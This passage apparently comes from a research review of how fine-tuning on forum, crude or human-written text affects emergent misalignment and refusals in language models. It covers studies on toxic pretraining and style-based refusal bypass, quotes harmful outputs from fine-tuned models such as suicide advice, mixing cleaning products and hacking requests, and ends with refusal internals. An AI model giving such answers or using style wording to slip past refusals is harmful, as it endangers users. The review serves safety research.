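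Training on junk text also weakened Llama in ways unrelated to safety. Its accuracy on hard school science questions, with step-by-step reasoning, was 77.2% at the start, 72.1% after training on the engagement controls and 57.2% after training on the engagement junk. It also answered without reasoning first more often. Its score on tests of finding information in long texts fell similarly, from 93.9 to 89.7 after the controls and 71.0 after the junk. The risk score may therefore partly reflect general deterioration.

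### The psychopathy scores

The study's best-known result concerns personality. Xing and colleagues gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire about everyday situations in which the answers express more or less of a trait. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on "engagement junk", which consisted of viral tweets. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the tweets made a harmless model highly psychopathic.

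The training procedure accounts for about half of that change. Llama scored 39.7 after training only on long posts that nobody had reacted to, so the procedure added 37.5 points and the junk added another 36.0. In the quality arm, Llama scored 25.8 after training on control posts and 46.1 after training on junk, so the procedure again contributed slightly more than the junk.

Llama came to choose the callous options in the psychopathy questions more often than the others. Random guessing alone could have raised its psychopathy score well above 2.2. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used the same questionnaire, describes four options per question, two of which count towards the trait, so a model that guessed would score about 50. But Llama's conscientiousness score stayed close to 90 in both engagement versions, so it was not guessing throughout the questionnaire.

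Still, the scores are erratic. A half-and-half mixture in the engagement arm gave 29.4, lower than the pure controls. In the quality arm, a mixture with 80% junk gave 9.3, also far below its controls. None of the other models behaved like Llama:

- Qwen2.5 7B went from 0.5 at the start to 0.3 after engagement controls and 1.1 after engagement junk.
- Qwen2.5 0.5B went from 9.5 to 4.4 and 12.2.
- Qwen3 4B went from 21.5 to 0.8 and 2.1, so even junk left it much lower than it began.

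Choosing a callous option from a list is also different from volunteering harmful advice to someone who mentions being bored. Xing and colleagues did not ask the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect broad misalignment. Their study is fair evidence that fine-tuning on tweets can weaken refusals more than fine-tuning on harmless instruction data does, at least in some models. Its only evidence on broad misalignment is one unstable questionnaire result from one model.

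### Human-written answers and GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers did put open-ended questions to models fine-tuned on human writing, as part of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Their main experiments used bad advice that GPT-4o had written, and they wanted to know whether the mistakes people naturally make would have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written answers and code:

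- 6,000 computer functions with security holes, taken from real projects, and 6,000 secure ones;
- 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 3,516 good ones;
- 1,876 defective items from a broad collection of questions and answers, and 6,000 sound items from the same collection.

The 1,876 defective items most resemble unmoderated forum text. Some were broken (for example, the answer referred to a graph the model could not see), and others had questions or answers that violated OpenAI's content policy. The researchers do not report the proportion of each. They also trained on several ordinary code and mathematics datasets.

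After only 5 to 10 training steps, some models gave moderate to high rates of misaligned answers to 44 questions chosen to elicit them. But the same models had begun to produce garbled text, and the two problems increased together. Once the researchers excluded models that were incoherent more than 5% of the time, or more than 15% by a looser definition, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

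The misaligned answers were also milder than those from models trained on synthetic bad advice. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. In an answer that could be a forum joke, it advised someone who wanted to keep a neighbour off the lawn to ask politely, then put up a "no trespassing" sign, then urinate on their own lawn every morning as the neighbour drives to work, to assert dominance. Harmful data produced only slightly more misalignment than its harmless counterpart, and not consistently. Human-written data also did not strongly activate the "toxic persona" feature that the researchers associate with broad misalignment.

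The researchers suspected that the cause was off-policy data. To test this, they had GPT-4o make minimal changes, many of them hard to notice at a glance, to the answers in four of the datasets. Models trained on the reworded answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. The content was nearly the same, so the unfamiliar wording of the original answers must have caused part of these problems. Similarly, in an experiment on harmless data, a small model lost fewer of its refusals when trained on its own answers.

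However, excluding incoherent models tends to remove the ones that human writing had changed most, because incoherence and misalignment rose together as training went on. Anyone who wants a chatbot to sound like a forum has to train past the point where its output becomes incoherent, or find settings that change its style while keeping it coherent. A judge model could also mistake slang and in-jokes for incoherence. The researchers do not rule out broad misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more plainly malicious.

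They repeated the tests on a version of GPT-4o that had no refusal training and that they had trained to answer every request. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers were already misaligned. In about half of these, the model responded to a request for help with an ordinary problem by recommending suicide, with instructions. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the rate to as much as three times the original level, and the answers stayed coherent.

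The additional misaligned answers were mostly of the kinds the model already gave, whereas synthetic bad advice made the same model misbehave on all kinds of questions. So the human writing seems to have amplified the model's existing faults without giving it a new character. The researchers do not know whether other models with small existing faults would respond the same way. If those models do, training on community text, even harmless text, is riskier when the starting model has had no refusal training.

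### Web documents about villains

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested more openly dark material. They searched four open models for internal features that made the models misaligned when amplified. They then ran one million web documents through the models to find the documents that activated those features most strongly. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, and sarcastic commentary. Many came from blogs, political opinion posts and fan sites.

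If such documents gave a model its misaligned characters during pretraining, training on them again might bring those characters out. Vetter and colleagues took the 50,000 documents that best matched one feature from each of three models. Automatic filters removed poor text and scored the rest for misalignment. Because web pages don't come with user prompts, a Llama model wrote a plausible one for each document. Vetter and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, and GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter while preserving the original content and tone.

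For a synthetic set from the same sources, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer for each document, using the document only as inspiration. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the models answered Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions many times. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model also found it reasonably coherent.

The table gives the results for 1,000 training pairs at the highest learning rate. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

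| Training data | Model | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | Gemma 2 9B | 2.3% | 73.3% | 8.6% |
| Human-written documents | Gemma 3 27B | 4.6% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Human-written documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 82.9% | 7.3% |
| Synthetic pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 6.3% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Synthetic pairs | Gemma 3 27B | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

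Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written documents do not reliably cause broad misalignment, while synthetic pairs with the same content do. Their strongest result with human text was a 4.6% misalignment rate in Gemma 3, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. At a learning rate ten times lower, Gemma 3 stayed mostly coherent after training on 500 documents, but only 0.8% of its answers were misaligned. Synthetic pairs made from documents that matched Gemma 3's feature also misaligned Gemma 2. At a middle learning rate, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned and 5.0% were incoherent. Training the same models on deliberately harmful, model-written advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%.

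The last column shows that, at the highest learning rate, much of the difference between human and synthetic text arises because human text left fewer answers coherent enough to count. These shares are based on very few answers, though. Llama's 7.3% is about 3 answers out of 41. Answers that barely pass a coherence check may also look misaligned because they are muddled, as OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-4o.

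For comparison, Vetter and colleagues put random human-written web pages through the same process. The results resembled those for the villain documents, with little misalignment and much incoherence, so there is no sign that dark human writing had an effect that ordinary human writing did not. The subject did matter for synthetic pairs. Gemma 3 was misaligned 4.0% of the time after training on pairs based on random pages, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the villain documents.

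The experiment leaves two possible explanations for why human text failed to cause broad misalignment. Answers written by a model may be easier for another model to learn from, or the human-written documents may not have resembled answers closely enough. The human-written pairs began with a question, but the reply was still a blog post or a character biography. Forum replies fall between these documents and answers, because they respond to someone. Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data had caused broad misalignment, and they suggest testing human-written questions and answers with the same dark content next.

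### The effect of data format

Two 2026 studies varied the format of harmful training data and found that the format strongly affects how far misalignment spreads. Both used model-written harmful answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about community text.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the data but kept its content. In one original example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant gives false medical advice. In the altered version, the user asks for a function that decides who may donate, and the assistant writes the same false rule into the code. They also recast odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and advice caused more misalignment than code overall.

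Their explanation is that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured resemblance as the distance between the model's internal activity on a test prompt and its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how harmful their answers to 822 real user prompts were. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Advice is closer than code to what people usually ask a chatbot, so fine-tuning on harmful advice affects more of its ordinary answers.

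Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's topic from the task it sets. They wrote twelve datasets of harmful answers, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all twelve and on prompts from 29 other subject areas. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the task than to those that shared the topic. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for example, tended to misbehave more when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

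The same pattern held for a small model that Askin and colleagues trained from scratch on an artificial language, where they could control exactly how similar the topics and tasks were. They also found that some prompts allow more misbehaviour than others. A question about a risky investment has many coherent but harmful answers, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics has hardly any.

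If these results carry over to human writing, the way developers prepare community text matters as much as its subject. Forum threads rewritten as questions and answers resemble an assistant's normal work more than raw posts do, so any harmful habits in the replies would spread more easily to ordinary conversations. A change of topic would do little to prevent this, and a model trained on a gaming forum could also give bad advice about money or health. A safety test made up of summaries or code could miss the problem.

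### 4chan text during pretraining

All the experiments so far added text to a model that had already had safety training, or at least instruction training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, reversed the order and used much cruder material. They trained small models from scratch on clean text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and abusive discussion. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic.

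Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value near 0 means that the concept has a direction almost to itself, and a value near 1 means that it nearly shares one with another concept. In a toy model, entanglement fell sharply as a rare concept became more common in the training data. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap with harmless concepts, and suppressing toxicity would then damage those too. As evidence that larger models behave similarly, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from internal activity slightly better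 in a model trained with 4chan than in one trained without it.

Before any correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, as most people would expect. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Google's Perspective tool rated the toxicity of their responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, and the table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

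| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on curated conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. It produced by far the largest benefit, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a very small one. The best proportion of 4chan text was about 10% for steering and 10% to 15% for the other methods, and toxicity rose again above those levels. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and it affected the 4chan model more than the clean one.

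Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. Exposure to 4chan therefore helped only when combined with later steering.

Tice and colleagues found a similar effect of order, although they used synthetic documents about AI systems rather than community text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and in some runs about 1% of the text described AI systems that deceive people or seek power. After pretraining, the model trained on these documents throughout chose the harmful option in 51% of test scenarios on the documents' subjects, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. After both models received the same safety training, the model trained on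 the documents was less misaligned than the ordinary one. When the same kind of documents appeared only near the end of pretraining, they shifted the model's choices more, and some of the harmful effect remained after safety training.

Neither study included a model that was fine-tuned on community text after its safety training, which is the order developers and hobbyists use. In both studies, the correction came after the bad text and could act on what the model had learned from it. When a hobbyist trains an aligned model on 4chan posts, nothing corrects what the model learns from them unless more safety training follows.

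## Experiments that change only the manner of speech

A forum reply differs from an assistant's answer in wording, subject, attitude and format, so an experiment on real posts can't isolate the effect of crude language. To isolate it, a researcher has to keep the content harmless and change only how the model talks. Most people who have tried something like this published their results on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, and tested for broad misalignment. One academic study of style tested refusals instead.

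### Encyclopedia answers with swearing

The most direct test of a crude voice is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, by the blogger megasilverfist. The blogger had noticed that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 avoided swearing even when asked to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, and swore only when directly asked to. Swearing goes against how developers train models, but most people would not call it harmful, so training a model to swear tests whether breaking a rule of this kind leads to wider misbehaviour.

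The experiment had five steps:

1. megasilverfist gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the titles of random English Wikipedia articles and asked it to describe each topic.
2. A second model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and advice the same.
3. The rewrites often added more than swear words, so two models screened them. Their instructions were to reject any answer that insulted the reader, disparaged a people or place, or added speculation.
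4. About 2,000 answers passed both screens. megasilverfist read 30 of the approved answers and found them satisfactory.
5. megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the swearing answers and another on the clean originals, then asked both copies the questions from Betley and colleagues' study of insecure code.

A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The blogger megasilverfist then read the 75 lowest-rated answers, and family members checked ten of the verdicts. Ten of the 75 answers were clearly malicious, and two more were selfish but not malicious. The other 63 were neither, so the judge's ratings greatly overstated the problem. The comparison model gave no malicious answers. The post doesn't give the total number of answers, so a misalignment rate can't be calculated.

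The fine-tuned model came across as a rude person who swears a lot. When a user said they were bored, it told them, in cruder words, not to be a wimp, and offered to help if they would say what was wrong. It said that as ruler of the world it would introduce a global minimum wage, ban nearly all fossil fuels and redistribute wealth on a huge scale. When offered a wish, it once asked for a body so that it could see the things it had read about. In one of its nastiest answers, it demanded that the user track down a woman who had left, whatever it took, and described her in degrading sexual terms.

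megasilverfist compares such answers to the behaviour of unpleasant people, and contrasts them with the "cartoonishly evil" answers of other misaligned models. The blogger considers the results consistent with the explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that training can give a model a new character. Models also gave misaligned answers when megasilverfist simply told them to swear, without any fine-tuning. If so, they may have associated swearing with bad behaviour before this training began.

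The clean and swearing answers also differed in how familiar they were to the model, a weakness in the comparison that the post does not discuss. Llama had written the clean answers, so training on them required very little change. The swearing answers came from a different model and were much less familiar. The experiments with reworded answers found that unfamiliar text can damage a model even when its content is harmless. Training a third copy on answers that the second model had rewritten in a polite but unusual style would show how much of the change came from the swearing. The model trained on swearing was also less coherent, which makes its stranger answers harder to interpret.

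### Correct answers about excrement

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) used training data that discussed a crude subject in polite language. Claude wrote 200 short questions with correct but scatological answers. For example, the assistant says dog poo when asked what one might find on a pavement, and suggests a stool sample when asked which test a doctor might order. A separate Claude session checked the answers and found nothing harmful.

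Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on these examples for three passes with the default settings. He then ran each of Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions 200 times and used GPT-4.1 mini to score the answers for harm and coherence. Most answers were harmless, but harmful ones were much more common than before fine-tuning. One harmful answer encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release toxic gas. Another responded to the offer of a wish with a request for a step-by-step guide to hacking a government database.

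Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, objected that fine-tuning even on harmless data can make 1–2% of a model's answers to these questions misaligned. Bostock collected 1,600 answers, so that rate would mean 16 to 32 misaligned ones. Evans suggested comparing the model with one trained on similar questions and ordinary answers. Bostock then had Claude answer the same questions normally and trained a control model on those answers with the same settings. The control gave fewer harmful answers, which suggests that the scatological theme contributed.

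The size of that contribution is unclear because Bostock published a plot of harm scores rather than a misalignment rate comparable to Evans's figure. One reader pointed out that the average harm score barely rose. Evans's 1–2% also depends on how the model was trained. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their misaligned models but with good answers, and the controls were hardly more misaligned than the models they started from.

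### Starting loss and the mystical version

The scatological answers also had a higher training loss than the control answers, which means the model assigned them much lower probability. Loss is measured here in nats. An average loss of $L$ nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ per token, so 3 nats means about 1 in 20 and 6 nats about 1 in 400.

Bostock reported that the loss fell from about 6 nats to about 1 on the scatological answers, and from about 3 to about 1 on the ordinary answers used as a control. Bostock acknowledged that the scatological model had in a sense received more fine-tuning. The extra harm could have come from this larger change rather than from the subject matter.

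A follow-up post, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), provides some evidence against that explanation. Its author kept Bostock's questions and scatological theme but had models rewrite the answers in the language of non-dualism, a family of spiritual teachings that the self and the world are not separate. For example, a farmer who spreads manure is "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". These answers were even less familiar to the model, yet training on them led to less misalignment.

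| Answers used for training | Starting loss | Typical probability per token | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 3 nats | 1 in 20 | Fewer than with scatological answers |
| Scatological | About 6 nats | 1 in 400 | Rare, but the most of the three |
| Scatological, in mystical wording | About 7 nats | 1 in 1,100 | Fewer than with plain scatological answers |

The mystical model never suggested hacking a government system or mixing cleaning products. Its high harm scores came from only two of the eight questions, one about making money quickly and one from a user fed up with their husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it replied that power is an illusion, and its answers scored as less harmful than the original GPT model's. The author also tried improving the style of the scatological answers without adding mysticism, and harmful answers still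 appeared.

The mystical answers had the highest starting loss but did not do the most damage, as they should have if starting loss alone determined it. But the comparison is not clean. A reader objected that the model had probably learned only to talk like a mystic, a far larger change than learning to mention excrement, and that the training answers no longer helped the user. A model that answers every question by declaring that all is one has little opportunity to give dangerous advice. The result still suggests that the kind of voice matters as well as its unfamiliarity, because some voices suit harmful answers better than others.

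Unfamiliar text may still contribute to the erosion. In a preliminary class project at Harvard, *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, students found that training models on their own regenerated answers improved alignment and coherence, while training them on other models' answers did harm.

### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found a much larger effect with data that was neither crude nor harmful. Woodruff had noticed that misaligned models tended to prefer art and music that most people dislike. To test whether training a model on unpopular preferences could also make it misaligned, Woodruff had Claude write open-ended questions about taste, with unpopular answers. In one example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos.

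After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses 15.9% of the time on the evaluations from the insecure-code study. That is close to the 20% that Betley and colleagues measured for insecure code, although they used GPT-4o. A control model trained on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, was notably less misaligned. Neither longer answers that explained the preference nor milder wording removed the effect. Woodruff found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

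This is the best controlled of the three informal experiments, since the two datasets differ mainly in whether people share the tastes. Li and colleagues have since found some support for it, as their models also became misaligned after training on the unpopular preferences.

However, Woodruff's list of tastes began with preferences that misaligned models had expressed, and Claude then extended it. The dataset may therefore contain the oddities that models most strongly connect with bad characters, and a random collection of minority tastes might have a weaker effect.

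Readers of the post raised two further objections. One reader suggested that the model might have learned to say unpopular things in general, some of which happen to be harmful. To test this, the reader proposed asking the model about popular advice that is arguably bad, such as following your passion when choosing a career. A model that had turned malicious should recommend it, while one that merely favoured unpopular views should reject it.

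The other objection, which applies directly to community text, is that the model may be reacting to someone breaking the norms of a conversation. On a doom metal forum, praising a funeral doom album is normal, while praising Taylor Swift might provoke people. The same preference could therefore be harmless in a forum thread but damaging when an assistant volunteers it to a stranger. Woodruff did not test this. If this explanation is right, developers who relabel forum replies as assistant answers could create the problem by removing the context that made the replies normal.

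### How judge models score crude language

These experiments depend on judge models, which are unreliable when the answer contains swearing. In a trial on 200 answers, megasilverfist found that the original judge gave low scores to harmless ones. One of these, an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault for a bored user, scored 10 out of 100. Betley and colleagues count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30, so this one would have counted as misaligned.

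megasilverfist switched to another judge model and told it that profanity was acceptable if the underlying message was helpful and harmless. The blogger then tested the new judge on 500 items drawn from the clean answers, the approved swearing answers and the rejected ones. The bias shrank but did not disappear. The judge could now mostly tolerate an ordinary answer with swear words added, but it still marked down answers that were gruff or sassy throughout. It gave 0 both to the answer that told a bored user not to be a wimp and to the one that demanded help tracking down a woman.

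*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites research in which judges in other settings favoured an authoritative tone and fluent style, both of which a forum voice usually lacks, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Judges agree only moderately with people even on answers from models with no training in slang. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of 0.60 with their judge's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. They consider this reliable enough for their purposes, but with a correlation of that size the judge could still be consistently biased against one style.

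Telling the judge to ignore tone can also hide a real problem. Calling a lonely user pathetic does harm mainly through tone, so the judge may miss the insult. Domingues and colleagues partly avoid this by giving their judges separate instructions for each kind of bad behaviour. A model that became abusive but still gave sound advice would score badly on abuse and normally on dangerous content, whereas a single alignment score would mix the two. However, they validated their judges against only one human annotator, and their experiments did not include a dataset of crude speech.

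### Separating carried-over style from misalignment

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) examines how much apparent misalignment is style or subject matter that has spread from the training data. A model trained on risky financial advice may give such advice when a user asks about money, as it was trained to do. It may also bring up risky investments when a user asks what it would wish for, which Hao and Andrews treat as a kind of overfitting. They call the result emergent misalignment only if the model becomes hostile or harmful across unrelated subjects.

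Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small aligned model, with LoRA on five datasets that people use in practice, covering medical reasoning, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. They then asked each version 48 questions from Betley and colleagues' study, 15 times each. GPT-4o scored the answers twice, first with the original instructions and then with new ones that described the training data and limited the count to misbehaviour beyond the data's subject and style.

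Several models looked misaligned under the judge's original instructions, but much of the effect disappeared under the new ones. When someone with no diving experience asked about trying scuba equipment alone in the sea, the fiction model replied with a long, surreal monologue about sharks, villas and paperwork. The original judge marked such drifting answers as misaligned, although the model was mostly writing fiction where it did not belong. With the new scoring, Hao and Andrews found only traces of broad misalignment, from the finance and fiction datasets and on certain types of questions.

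Hao and Andrews also tested typing habits common in chats. Starting from 16,000 preferred answers in HH-RLHF, they made versions in all capitals, in lower case, without punctuation and with a Reddit-style quotation marker at the start. None of these caused significantly more misalignment than the unaltered answers, which is mildly reassuring for anyone training a chatbot to type in lower case. But the preferred answers in HH-RLHF can be bad, because annotators only had to prefer them to an alternative, and Hao and Andrews say they can't draw strong conclusions from the comparison.

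Hao and Andrews's stricter definition of emergent misalignment helps show what fine-tuning has done to a model, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is safe to use. The customer-support version told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. Hao and Andrews attribute this answer to lost knowledge, so they don't count it as emergent misalignment. But the user could still be electrocuted, so a developer about to release a chatbot needs to count such answers whatever their cause.

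Jan Betley, who led the insecure-code study, drew a related distinction in a comment on the post. He argued that some misaligned answers clearly unrelated to the training data are enough to show that a model is broadly misaligned. Comparing how misaligned two models are is harder, because one may carry over more of its training style. A comparison between a forum-trained model and a polite one has this problem, since the forum style will appear in nearly every answer.

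### Style and refusals

The profanity experiment and the other informal ones did not measure whether models still refused harmful requests. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) measured this for more ordinary styles in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and removed any words that only specified the form of the answer, so "Create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". One Mistral model refused the short version and complied with the long one. Of the 36 models tested, 32 complied more often when the request included the style wording.

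Xiao and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate a style with harmless requests if they see it often enough in training. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, rewritten to ask for a list, a poem or no particular style. They had GPT-4o write the answers and removed any that contained safety-related content. The attack success rate rose sharply when harmful requests used the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions without the style reduced the increase. Whether the style wording came at the beginning or end of a request made little difference.

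Lists and poems are very different from forum slang, so this is indirect evidence about community text. But if slang works the same way, a model trained on a forum would be most likely to comply with harmful requests written the way forum members write. Standard safety tests, which mostly use complete, formal sentences, could then miss much of the damage. A developer could check by rewriting the test requests in the community's style and running both versions before and after fine-tuning.

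### Swearing without hostility

The three informal experiments show that a dataset can pass a check for harmful content and still make a model behave worse on unrelated questions, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens. megasilverfist and Bostock each used one small model, and neither reports repeating a run with a different random seed. Bostock also used only 200 examples, while Domingues and colleagues require at least 4,000 for their main comparison to reduce the chance that a weak result reflects too little data.

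Community text also often contains the abuse that megasilverfist tried hardest to remove from the profanity dataset. The screening models were instructed to reject phrases such as "you sick bastard" and offensive remarks about ethnic groups. On many forums, such language appears alongside the swearing. Training on unfiltered posts therefore teaches a model to use crude vocabulary and to express contempt for the person it is talking to, and the profanity experiment does not measure the added effect of that contempt.

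Training a model on both polite instructions and hostile forum posts could also make the erosion of its safety training harder to detect. In *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, a researcher trained a model on equal numbers of aligned answers in Standard American English and misaligned answers in African American Vernacular English. The model became considerably more misaligned on text in that dialect than on standard text, although the dialect itself was not harmful. A model trained on polite instructions and hostile posts might likewise behave well towards a tester who writes formally and badly towards a user who writes in slang.

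Other differences could make community text less likely than these datasets to cause broad misalignment. Models wrote the swearing, scatological and aesthetic answers, and all three datasets paired a question with a direct reply. Human-written text has tended to make models incoherent before it makes them clearly misaligned, and raw posts look less like an assistant's normal work. These experiments don't show whether hostility outweighs those differences. Many of megasilverfist's rejected rewrites contain the hostility that the approved ones lack. Training a third copy of Llama on them would be an easy first step and would help separate the effects of hostility and swearing, provided that a person read the results as well as a judge model.

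## Inside the model: how refusals fail while knowledge of harm remains

The experiments so far evaluated models by their answers. When a fine-tuned model explains how to poison someone, it may have stopped distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, researchers measure the model's internal activity.

Llama-3.1-8B passes each token of a prompt through 32 layers. Each layer adjusts the token's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and a final calculation turns the last state into a score for every possible next token. Researchers say that a model recognises harm when harmful and harmless requests produce reliably different internal states.

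### Recognition and refusal are separate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests produced similar states whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the formatting, the states grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that it accepted produced states similar to those of accepted harmless requests.

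They then asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, while pushing the models' internal state towards either harmfulness or refusal. The push towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the push towards refusal generally left it at "No", even though that push makes a model refuse harmless instructions. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal judgement of harm barely changed.

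The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* says that the harmfulness direction can differ between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent across them. This could explain why training on one subject weakens refusals on others. If training on posts from a gaming forum weakens a shared refusal signal, the model may also comply with requests about drugs or fraud.

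Much of a model's ability to recognize harmful prompts seems to come from pretraining. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It scored 0.907 to 0.944 on base models without safety training and 0.946 to 0.976 on their aligned versions. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared in the prompt scored about 0.84, so the probe may partly be detecting vocabulary.

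After the researchers trained six aligned models on 100 harmful examples each, the original probes still scored between 0.750 and 0.995. But the internal states had shifted so much that the probes' old cut-off between harmful and harmless classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 measurements. A later layer that relied on a similar cut-off would miss many harmful requests even though the internal states still distinguished them from harmless ones.

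Safety training appears to change relatively little in a model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that three common methods alter the model's weights only minimally. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), most of the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart lies in the first few tokens of the answer. Guo and colleagues claim that safety training mostly teaches a model to turn its existing recognition of harm into a refusal, which fits both findings. They also argue that fine-tuning disturbs this step.

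### Curvature and the last layer

Guo and colleagues' evidence begins with curvature, which here means how sensitive a model's refusals are to small changes in its weights. Suppose someone moves an aligned model's weights $\theta^*$ a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction $v_i$. Its answers to harmful requests then change by about

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*+\alpha v_i) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\alpha^2$$

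where $L_{\text{safe}}$ measures the average difference between the old and new answer probabilities, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step in the first changes the refusals a hundred times as much as an equal step in the second.

Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. In their starting model, the steepest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Refusals therefore depend on fewer directions than science knowledge does, though the difference is not always large. A separate estimate of how many directions matter gave 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

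Training on about 10,000 extra refusals lowered the steepest curvature roughly a hundredfold in most layers, which should have made refusals less sensitive to small weight changes. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer. In a model trained on science questions, the same examples raised the curvature for science knowledge in that part only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning leaves most of the model's safety-related processing intact but makes the final step to a refusal fragile.

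The 11.2-fold rise in curvature may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the size of the weight update that each example refusal would produce in training. This update is small for a model that already refuses confidently, and it grows when the model stops refusing for any reason. The measurement is therefore better evidence of where the change is concentrated than of what caused it.

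### The refusal–compliance margin

To see what the model computes when it reads a harmful request, Guo and colleagues took the internal state after each layer and converted it into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated a refusal–compliance margin,

$$m_\ell(x)=r_\ell(x)-c_\ell(x)$$

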